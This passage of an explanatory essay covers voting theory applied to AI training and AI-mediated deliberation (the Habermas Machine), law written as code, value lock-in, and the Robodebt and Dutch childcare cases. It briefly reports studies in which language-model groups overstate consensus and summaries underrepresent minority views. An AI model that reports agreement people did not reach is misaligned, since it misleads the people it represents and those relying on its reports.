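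Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Some of its answers mention the Pell Grant, American government aid for students from low-income families. Suppose that 80 out of 100 students are well off and find this information a slight nuisance, losing 1 point of benefit each, while the other 20 gain 50 points each. Including it produces a net benefit of 20 × 50 − 80 × 1, or 920 points. But the answer that includes it loses 80 per cent of comparisons, so it scores about 1.4 points, or ln(80/20), lower than the answer without it. The gap would be the same if each poorer student gained 5,000 points from the information. The training therefore teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out.

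Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, however many it has. The standard method ranks answers by average benefit if people's disagreements amount to random noise of the same kind for every answer. The researchers caution that simply following the strongest preferences could be dangerous, because it could mean catering to the most extreme people.

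The example assumes that students always pick the answer they prefer, even when they hardly care. If the well-off students instead chose almost at random, picking the grant answer 48 per cent of the time, and the poorer students always picked it, that answer would win 58.4 per cent of comparisons. Inconsistency in people's choices can therefore reveal how strongly they feel.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) puts a limit on the damage when people choose in this noisy way. With utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, the best option's average utility is at most

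((*β*/2) × (1 + e^−*β*) / (1 − e^−*β*))²

times that of the Borda winner, where *β* measures how reliably people pick the option they like better. With *β* at 1, somebody choosing between the best and worst possible options picks the best 73 per cent of the time, and the limit is 1.17. With *β* at 10, she almost never makes a mistake, and the limit rises to 25.

Since training works like a Borda count, raters can gain by misreporting, as the supporters of blue did. The analogy with voting has limits, though. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot has a vast range of possible answers and changes as developers collect more comparisons.

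Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. They tested this on a mix of comparisons, in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful, without labelling which was which. The method in effect detected the conflict. In one version, the answers explained 53 per cent of the variation in scores for the mixed data, compared with 89 and 77 per cent for the separate sets.

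The researchers then made a more cautious version by scoring each answer near the bottom of its range. On jailbreak prompts, this version scored the harmful answer higher 13 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for the standard method. Developers can use the wider range to see where raters disagree, but they still have to decide how cautious to be.

### Letting a model write the options

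Another way to protect minorities is to choose several outcomes instead of one. In generative social choice, which Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, introduced, a language model writes a short list of statements that together represent a population. For 100 participants and five statements, the procedure is:

1. The model reads what the participants have written and looks for a statement that would suit some 20 of them as well as possible, judged by the least satisfied of the 20.
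2. The program puts that statement on the list and sets aside the 20 people whom it suits best.
3. The program repeats both steps with everyone who is left, until it has five statements.

If 20 or more people would all rate some other statement "excellent", even one nobody has written yet, the procedure guarantees that at least one of them is matched to a statement he or she rates at least that highly. The same applies at every other level of the scale. The guarantee therefore holds for a like-minded fifth of the population whatever the majority prefers, but it doesn't cover a like-minded tenth.

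The proof assumes that the language model predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. In tests, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, although they put pairs of ratings in the right order 87 per cent of the time. A sequel, also called *Generative Social Choice* (2025), proves a weaker guarantee for imperfect models. Roughly, if predictions are off by at most *β* points and the written statements fall short of the best by at most *δ*, the guarantee weakens by 2*β* + *δ*. Even if no prediction were off by more than one point, prediction errors alone would weaken the guarantee by two points, so the current guarantee is loose.

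The trial results were better than that suggests. In August 2024, Fish and colleagues asked 100 Americans for their views on abortion and produced five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice, one was pro-life, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but said it should be legal in cases of hardship. The researchers then asked 100 other people to rate the statements, and matched 20 people to each statement to make the average rating as high as possible.

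| | New procedure | GPT-4o asked directly for five statements |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Represented "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| Represented less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group with a shared complaint | 5 | 9 |

A group has a shared complaint if every member would rate the same statement on the rival list higher than any member rates their own. Neither list failed this test, because no group with a shared complaint had the 20 members needed to break the guarantee. However, the test compared each list only with the other list's five statements. The procedure had only a small advantage over asking the chatbot directly. Its main benefit is that people can check the result against a stated standard. Fish and colleagues suggest a final vote in which participants compare the list with one another's statements, so that people, not the model,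 make the final decision.

A legislature that publishes five statements about abortion can't enact all five. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi and Gölz (2026) study how to choose a single statement. They argue that systems which use a voting rule to choose it have no clear definition of common ground, and they propose a definition based on vetoes. Roughly, a fifth of the population can block a statement if they all prefer the same four-fifths of the possible statements to it. The larger the group, the fewer alternatives its members need to agree on. Their algorithm samples people and statements to find a statement that almost no group can block. So far they have tested it only on synthetic preferences.

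*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies fairness criteria as a language model chooses each successive piece of text. One of its methods maximises the product of the members' utilities, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the sum of their logarithms. Another maximises the utility of the least satisfied member. In the example of the two incomes, the first method would pick policy B and the second policy C, so using AI to draft a compromise still requires a choice between formulas.

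### The Habermas Machine

The best-known system for drafting compromises is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

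In a typical round, five people spend five minutes privately writing their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses the predicted rankings to run a simulated election. Members then rank the drafts that did best and write criticisms of the winner, and the system produces revised drafts for another vote.

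In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain why the system counts rankings. An earlier version used formulas ranging from weighing everyone's predicted agreement equally to considering only the most dissatisfied member. Such formulas compare the strength of one person's feelings with another's, and people may gain by exaggerating. Rankings avoid that comparison, but Arrow's theorem then applies. The designers chose a voting rule that at least prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

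To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups and had one member of each write a rival statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The mediators had been trained and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, though people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. According to the article's summary, outside judges rated the machine higher for perceived fairness. In the detailed results, the judges thought its statements less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion, but their ratings didn't differ significantly on whether the statements summarised opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

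The process also brought groups closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Agreement did not rise among people who only read one another's opinions. However, in an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly in the rounds that human mediators won. The benefit may therefore come from having any mediator consult people privately and propose a compromise.

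A minority can gain influence over the wording of a group's statement while losing supporters. In divided groups, an average of 29 per cent of members held the minority view. By a statistical measure of the wording, that view had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the versions revised after members criticised them. Yet the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in only 20 to 26 per cent. Whether 0.36 is a fair correction or too much is another value judgment, and the designers could change the figure by adopting a different voting rule.

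The researchers also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. They found some evidence that groups that deliberated separately moved in the same direction on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinions on Brexit didn't move. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts. However, the assembly had no expert witnesses or fact-finding, so the shifts don't show that people had become better informed.

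Nobody outside DeepMind appears to have repeated the main experiments. Cohen and Kugelberg (2025) suggest in a letter to *Science*, *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, that people may trust the machine because they think it is objective and don't realise how much depends on choices such as the ranking method. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts that the findings are statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. Approval of a statement is weak evidence that AI has done this, because people can agree on wording for poor reasons. For example, a statement that the voting age "deserves careful thought" might win wide approval because it leaves out the disagreement.

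The Habermas Machine has been tested only on small groups, and larger ones may be harder to represent. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had language models summarise 1,000 opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. Every model's summaries were worse at representing people who thought they were in a minority. The study didn't use the Habermas Machine's simulated election, which might reduce the problem.

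*Habermolt* (2026) proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because citizens have little time to read and reply. But *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that simulated groups agreed more readily than the human groups they were meant to reproduce. AI representatives could therefore report an agreement that the people they represent would not have reached.

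### Deliberation, representation and bargaining

Counting votes has advantages over discussion. A shy person's ballot has the same weight as a practised speaker's, and anyone with the ballots and the rule can check the result. In citizens' assemblies, by contrast, groups with more time and money can dominate. A committee that decides by discussion also needs a rule for when to stop, and talking until the most stubborn member gives in is probably a worse rule than a vote.

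But counting votes takes people's views as they are. Tacchetti and colleagues call training AI on votes "only a limited version of democracy" because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. They also warn that the simple majority vote in the Democratic AI experiments could disenfranchise people with legitimate minority views. In a discussion, people may learn something that changes their ranking or think of an option that wasn't on the list. The well-off students in the Pell Grant example might stop objecting to the information if a classmate explained what it meant to her.

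Some critics think it is a mistake to aim for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that a machine built to maximise consensus conflicts with Habermas's own theory, which does not require discussion to aim at consensus. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) adds that equal voice and reasoned justification may conflict with people's wish to be told they are right and to avoid arguments. A mediator trained on approval ratings could learn to satisfy that wish, so its developers would need to assess the quality of the discussion as well as how much people liked the result.

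Unlike a formula, an elected representative can also explain a decision to the people who lost, and voters can remove her if they reject the explanation. She can also bargain across issues. Suppose three districts are voting on two projects. The north would gain 10 from a clinic, and the other two districts would lose 2 each. The south would gain 10 from a bridge, and the other two would lose 2 each. Taken separately, each project loses by two votes to one. If the north and south agree to support each other's project, both pass. The north and south then gain 8 each and the east loses 4, for a total gain of 12. The bargain reflects how strongly each district feels without anyone having to measure it.

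Bargaining can also leave the districts worse off overall. If each project were worth only 3 to its district, the north and south would still gain 1 each from the same deal, but the east would lose 4. The east has nothing to trade in either case. A minority that nobody needs as a partner may do better under a rule that guarantees it a share.

Formulas and deliberation can also work together. In the early 2000s, the American system for allocating donated kidneys considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant would add. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe objections to this system, including that it might discriminate against older people and neglect medical urgency. In a process that took 20 years and many rounds of public consultation, the system's designers replaced it with a formula that weighs ten factors. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the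 new formula.

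## Building a contested model of values into infrastructure

The kidney formula went through many rounds of public consultation, but other formulas get far less discussion before they are built into systems that people can't avoid. Infrastructure here means a system that others must use, or one that decides unless somebody intervenes. It includes programs that calculate welfare benefits, legislation written as computer code, and AI models that many institutions consult. A contested value is a judgment that informed people reasonably disagree about, such as how much proof a government should need before it demands money back from a poor person.

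### Law that a computer can run

Rules as code is legislation or regulation written in a form that a computer can execute. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language for this purpose, designed with lawyers. The language is intended for taxes, family benefits, pensions and other areas where the legal text amounts to a calculation. The programmer puts each paragraph of the statute next to its translation into code, so that a lawyer can compare the two.

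Their main example is Section 121 of the US tax code. People who sell their home pay no tax on up to $250,000 of the profit if they owned it and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. Simplified, part of the program looks like this:

```
rule ownership_test_met under condition
  days_owned_in_last_five_years >= 730
consequence fulfilled

definition tax_free_limit equals $250,000

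exception definition tax_free_limit
  under condition qualifying_couple
  consequence equals $500,000
```

The last three lines raise the limit for certain married couples. Statutes usually give a general rule and then its exceptions, and Catala keeps that order. If two rules apply and nobody has marked one of them as the exception, the program stops with an error.

These few lines settle questions that the statute left open. The figure of 730 depends on every year having 365 days, which a separate tax regulation confirms. The statute also doesn't say whether the two years of ownership and the two years of residence must coincide. Merigoux and colleagues count them separately, so someone who rented a house for two years, then bought it and let it to others for two more, passes both tests. The program takes the dates of residence as input, so whoever enters them must first decide what counts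 as living somewhere, for example when someone divides the year between two homes.

Programmers can easily make some of these choices without noticing. Under Section 121, a widow can use the $500,000 limit if she sells within two years of her husband's death. Suppose he died on 29 February 2004. Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024), in *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law*, show that Java's standard date library puts the end of the two years at 28 February 2006, while Coreutils, a common set of command-line tools, puts it at 1 March. If she sold on 1 March at a profit of $500,000, the programmer's choice of software would determine whether she owed tax on $250,000 of it, even if the programmer had never thought about leap years.

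Monat and colleagues built a tool that finds such cases by checking whether a result would change if the program rounded dates the other way. It found several in a Catala version of the French rules on housing benefit. Merigoux and colleagues discovered a bug in the official program for French family benefits while translating the law into code. Writing law as code can therefore expose ambiguities and mistakes that had gone unnoticed.

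### The argument that values could get stuck

Lock-in is a state in which a rule or value is so embedded that changing it becomes very costly or impossible. The argument that AI and automation make it more likely has four premises:

1. A working model has to settle disputed judgments.
2. Once the model is part of infrastructure, those judgments are hard to see and costly to change.
3. The model shapes the behaviour and opinions that people later use to confirm it.
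4. Its errors fall on everyone at once.

If all four hold, a society could end up living by a value judgment that it never chose and is poorly placed to question.

The least controversial claim is that a program has to settle judgments that a law can leave open. Congress could ignore 29 February because a court might never have to rule on it, but a program has to return a date. Larger judgments also have to be settled, because a program can't rank policies without a formula, and reasonable formulas disagree. A program can decline to decide, as Catala does when rules conflict and Monat and colleagues' date library can do when a date is ambiguous, but only in disputes the designers foresaw. Each refusal also takes up staff time that automation was supposed to save, and somebody who needs the money for rent has to go without it in the meantime.

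There is good evidence that old systems are hard to inspect and replace. Merigoux and colleagues report that France processes its income tax with a system designed in 1990. It has 80,000 lines of code in its own programming language, and only a handful of experts can audit it. The US tax authority relies on infrastructure from the Kennedy era and keeps postponing its replacement. France tried three times to modernise its military payroll, which has 174 kinds of bonus and supplement, and had to scrap the result. Some families received a payslip for three cents, and others learned years later that they owed the state huge sums.

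Defenders of automation can reply that ordinary law entrenches contested values too. Congress set the $250,000 limit in Section 121 in 1997 without linking it to inflation, and it had not changed when Merigoux and colleagues translated the section into code. Statutes are also hard to read. Section 121 states a rule, changes it several paragraphs later and cancels it further on, so a reader who stops early gets the wrong answer. An auditor can at least run 10,000 invented households through an explicit program and see who loses, which nobody can do with the informal practices of a benefits office.

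This reply is strong when the code is public, but weaker for a neural network, because nobody wrote down the judgments it applies and an auditor can only infer them from tests. Automation also removes a check that existed when officials applied the law. An official who sees a rule producing an absurd result can hesitate, ask a colleague or put the file aside, whereas a program applies the rule until somebody changes it.

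The claim that errors fall on everyone is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose 100 benefit offices each interpret a new rule separately, and each has a 5 per cent chance of getting it wrong. On average five offices will make the mistake, and about 98 per cent of the time the number will be between one and ten. If all 100 use one program with the same 5 per cent chance of error, the average is still five, but there is now a 5 per cent chance that every office makes the mistake, and otherwise none do. For example, an incorrect implementation of the rules for US Covid-19 relief payments gave nearly a million Americans the wrong amount or nothing.

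A shared error has advantages. It treats like cases alike, a single correction fixes it for everyone, and a large group of victims can sue together. Separate offices can each be prejudiced in different ways that never appear in aggregate figures. But when every office gives the same wrong answer, no claimant can point to a neighbour whom another office treated correctly. The same applies when many agencies consult one language model. Most of the models in an earlier experiment tended to read rules broadly without being told to, and if one such model advised every agency in a country, its tendency would become national policy without anyone deciding to adopt it.

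### Does AI create the opinions that confirm it?

The feedback premise is the most worrying of the four, because a society could notice and correct the other problems if people's judgment remained independent of the system. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, tested this premise for language models. Developers train these models on what people write and prefer. People then adopt some of the models' opinions, and developers train the next models on the result. Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that this loop will eventually lead a population to hold false beliefs with great confidence.

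They began with a mathematical model in which one AI adviser and *N* − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity. Everyone makes noisy measurements of it. In each round, the AI combines the people's beliefs, giving each a weight of *λ*₁ relative to its own evidence, and each person then gives the AI's answer a weight of *λ*₂. People treat that answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The group is certain to end up with a false belief if

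(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ > 1

To see why, suppose everybody's confidence rises by one unit. The AI's confidence then rises by (*N* − 1) × *λ*₁, and when people consult it, each person's confidence rises by that amount times *λ*₂. If this last rise is less than one unit, the group is below the threshold and finds the truth. If it is more than one unit, each round of consultation raises confidence by more than the round before. Confidence then grows exponentially, while new measurements add to it only at a steady rate, so chance errors in the early measurements outweigh everything people observe later.

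With 100 people, weights of just over 0.1 are enough for lock-in, but the threshold depends on how the AI treats large groups. If it gives each person a weight of 0.01, which in effect averages their opinions, the left-hand side is *λ*₂. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual usually falls as a group grows. They also leave out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than people. The model can explain how a group becomes too sure of itself, but it can't show whether the group has settled on a bad value, because a contested value has no correct quantity to measure.

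In a simulation, 100 language-model agents held opinions on four topics from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. They repeatedly consulted an "authority", which was the same language model summarising their own views. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, the average rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9. An authority that only averaged opinions would have kept it near 0.5, so some of the movement may come from the language model's own biases. The researchers also told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence.

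The real-world data came from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured how varied they were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. By the researchers' main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When they followed the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for other influences, all six of their measures showed less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

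Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. People may have used the newer versions for different tasks. What people type into a chatbot is also a poor guide to what they believe, and a narrower range of topics doesn't show that they hold false beliefs nobody can dislodge. The study explains clearly how the feedback could work and gives a reason to look for it, but it doesn't establish that chatbots are locking in anyone's values.

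### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used no machine learning, but it is one of the best-documented cases of a disputed rule built into a system that people couldn't avoid. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with the earnings employers had reported to the tax office. If a recipient didn't explain a discrepancy, the scheme spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole financial year.

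Suppose a man earns A$26,000 between July and December, or A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. He then loses his job, correctly reports no income for the other 13 fortnights, and receives a benefit of A$500 in each. To keep the sums simple, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
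| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit he received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due after averaging | A$50 | A$50 |

The annual total is still A$26,000, but he now appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight when he had no work. The program would calculate an overpayment of A$450 for each of those fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, and a 10 per cent penalty would bring his debt to A$6,435. Applied consistently, averaging would also mean that he was owed A$50 for each fortnight he worked, but the scheme checked only for overpayments.

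The assumption that earnings were steady was wrong for nearly all welfare recipients who had any. According to figures published by Austaxpolicy, the share of these recipients whose income was stable over the year ranged from less than 3 per cent for those on youth payments to between 5 and 10 per cent for those on parenting payments. Of those with variable incomes, more than 80 per cent had periods when their earnings were over A$200 a fortnight above or below their average.

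The programmers' averaging formula also replaced Parliament's answer to a contested question about values with a different one. Australian law based each payment on a person's actual income in that fortnight, because Parliament wanted to support people when they were in need. Someone could reasonably prefer to judge need over a year, as income taxes usually do, but that would be a different welfare system from the one Parliament chose.

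A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quotes its verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to the Commission's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipients and asked employers for details. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 cases with as little human involvement as possible, and recipients had to disprove the debt themselves. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months.

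By January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 76 per cent of the people who had gone through its online system. According to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme 'cruel and crude'*, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that it collected over A$750 million of this from 381,000 people and agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020. The government had expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but the Commission, as cited in the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, estimated that the scheme cost the state a net A$565 million.

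Robodebt supports the claim that errors fall on everyone at once. After a limited release to about 1,000 people, the department began sending 20,000 notices a week. There was also a simple kind of feedback, because the program treated silence as agreement, although many people had moved house and never received the letter. Others logged on and correctly confirmed their annual income but were not warned that the program would spread it across the year. A debt that arose because somebody had moved looked like any other overpayment in the department's records.

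The evidence that embedded judgments are hard to see and change is mixed. Debt notices didn't explain the calculation, and iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission's description of the system as "extremely rigid". But by the end of 2016, newspapers were full of stories about false debts, and the national association of welfare charities had explained the flaw in averaging to the minister. The department also paused the software in January 2017 to fix problems and then restarted it, so switching it off wasn't hard.

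Officials did most of the concealing in Robodebt. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme was consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people of corruption. The scheme ended only after the government's chief legal adviser said in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. Robodebt was hard to change because the government had counted on the savings and officials would face blame.

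### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, a similar disaster happened without such a gap between the law and its administration. Parents received childcare allowances in advance and had to account for them later. If they had failed to pay part of their own contribution or couldn't document it, the tax authority often reclaimed the entire allowance, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The authority also used a risk-scoring program to help choose whom to check, and one of the program's indicators was non-Dutch nationality. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years before abandoning it in October 2019. A parliamentary committee condemned the parents' treatment in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

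Checking code against the law protects people only when the code departs from the law. An auditor who compared Robodebt's formula with the statute would have found the error. In the Netherlands, the same check would have found that full repayment matched the law as the courts then read it, so code that followed the law perfectly would have reproduced the injustice. The Dutch case also weakens the idea that automation is the main cause of lock-in, because judges and officials kept the harsh rule in place for years by following precedent.

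### Governments that use AI to write law

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has announced the most ambitious plan to use AI in lawmaking. Al Ahdal (2025), in *Smart Legislation with Human Oversight*, reports that the UAE Cabinet approved a "regulatory intelligence" system in April 2025 and set up an office to lead the use of AI in drafting and updating laws. The Decoder's *UAE bets big on AI to literally rewrite the rules* notes that most governments were still testing AI on back-office tasks.

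The UAE government published a white paper in January 2026, written with the AI company Presight and the consultancy PwC. Nandkeolyar's *UAE introduces inaugural whitepaper on regulatory intelligence at Davos* describes the white paper's central proposal as a real-time digital model of all the country's regulation, in which AI assists and humans have final authority. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the system would look for gaps and conflicts between laws, draft new legislation within limits that people set, and monitor each law's effects against defined metrics. Officials could then use the results to issue guidance or adjust the law.

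In November 2026 the system was still in development. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report, covers a speech by Maryam Al Hammadi, the minister responsible. She said the government hoped to open the system to public bodies, legislators and legal specialists the following year, and to speed up the legislative cycle by up to 70 per cent. Specialists would review the drafts. Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority* reports that the UAE also aims to move half of its federal government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years.

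Human review of each draft is a safeguard, but the metrics may matter more than the drafts. If the system measures a business law by the number of new companies, it will detect when a rule delays registrations and suggest relaxing it, but it will not detect that workers have lost protection unless somebody has chosen to measure that too. The choice of metrics therefore sets what the system optimises, as the planner's formula does in *The AI Economist*, and it deserves at least as much scrutiny as the wording of any single law. Feedback is also a risk, because the same system would propose a change, monitor its effects and interpret the public's reaction. A 70 per cent faster cycle would help if the time saved comes from searching old statutes, but it would be harmful if it comes from the weeks opponents have to organise.

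### Which safeguards would have helped?

Publishing a model's assumptions is the easiest protection. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments tell people when a program makes decisions, explain in plain language how it works, and release the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also wanted officials to document the assumptions behind any savings they promise. If the proposal to Cabinet had contained the sentence "we will assume that people earn the same amount every fortnight", ministers would at least have had a reason to ask whether this was true. But the public knew about income averaging for almost three years before it stopped. Publication works only if somebody who reads the assumptions has the power to act on them. A language model's assumptions can't be read from its parameters, so an agency would have to publish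 test cases and the model's answers.

Running several rival models can show which results depend on a disputed choice. Monat and colleagues' tool does this for dates by comparing different ways of rounding. A second Robodebt program that used real fortnightly earnings would have calculated a different income from the first for at least nine in ten people who had any earnings, and the department could have sent those cases to its staff. But the department wanted to use averages because fortnightly records were expensive to collect. Rival models are also less independent than they look if their developers trained them on the same text. Similarly, two programs that both averaged incomes would have produced identical results. When models give different results because they are built on different values, somebody still has to choose between them.

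With an expiry date, a model lapses unless someone justifies renewing it. This should help against inertia, but the government chose to expand Robodebt. It had two occasions to reconsider the scheme, in its budget updates of 2015 and 2016–17, and extended it to further years each time. Renewal is of little use unless it requires new evidence, such as a random sample of debts that staff have checked by hand. The evidence should come from outside the system, since a model that influences its own records will tend to look accurate in them. Benefit programs also need a fallback so that people can still buy food if the model lapses.

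The right to appeal to a person works best for correcting individual mistakes. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's finding that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. Robodebt's victims always had a formal right to object, but the department deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number out of its letters so that people would respond online, and in early trials only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact. Even if all of them had received a perfect review, the other 60 per cent would still have faced an averaged debt. An appeal also leaves the rule in place for everyone else. The Commission therefore recommended that the benefits agency identify tribunal cases that raise important legal questions and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal publish its significant decisions. It also wanted debt collection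 to stop while a person disputes the debt, unless the law expressly says otherwise.

The other safeguards do not settle who was entitled to make the value judgment. The legislature has the best claim to make it, by a vote. Officials knew in 2015 that averaging probably required new legislation. The Commission observed that such a law would have met opposition in Parliament and among the public, because it would have changed the basis of payments people had received years earlier. The proposal avoided that debate by stating that no legislation was necessary. The Commission recommended that budget proposals be required to state whether they need a change in the law and to include any legal advice on the question. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since implemented the recommendations on the budget process.

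Legislators can't vote on every rounding rule, and few would know how to judge a proposal to maximise equality times productivity. They could vote on examples instead. A minister could show them what a nurse, a pensioner and a shop owner would each gain or lose under three formulas, and the legislature could then approve one formula together with the results it must produce in those cases. Any later version of the software that changed those results would need the legislature's approval again. Officials could settle smaller questions themselves, as long as they published a list of them.

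A vote can still produce a bad rule. The Dutch parliament, for example, had passed the law under which parents lost their allowances. The people most affected by a benefit formula are often a minority with little political influence, and some of the Dutch parents could not vote in national elections because they weren't citizens. The parents needed courts to protect them from disproportionate penalties, but for years the courts were unwilling to do so. Still, legislators can repeal a formula they voted for, and voters can find out who supported it.
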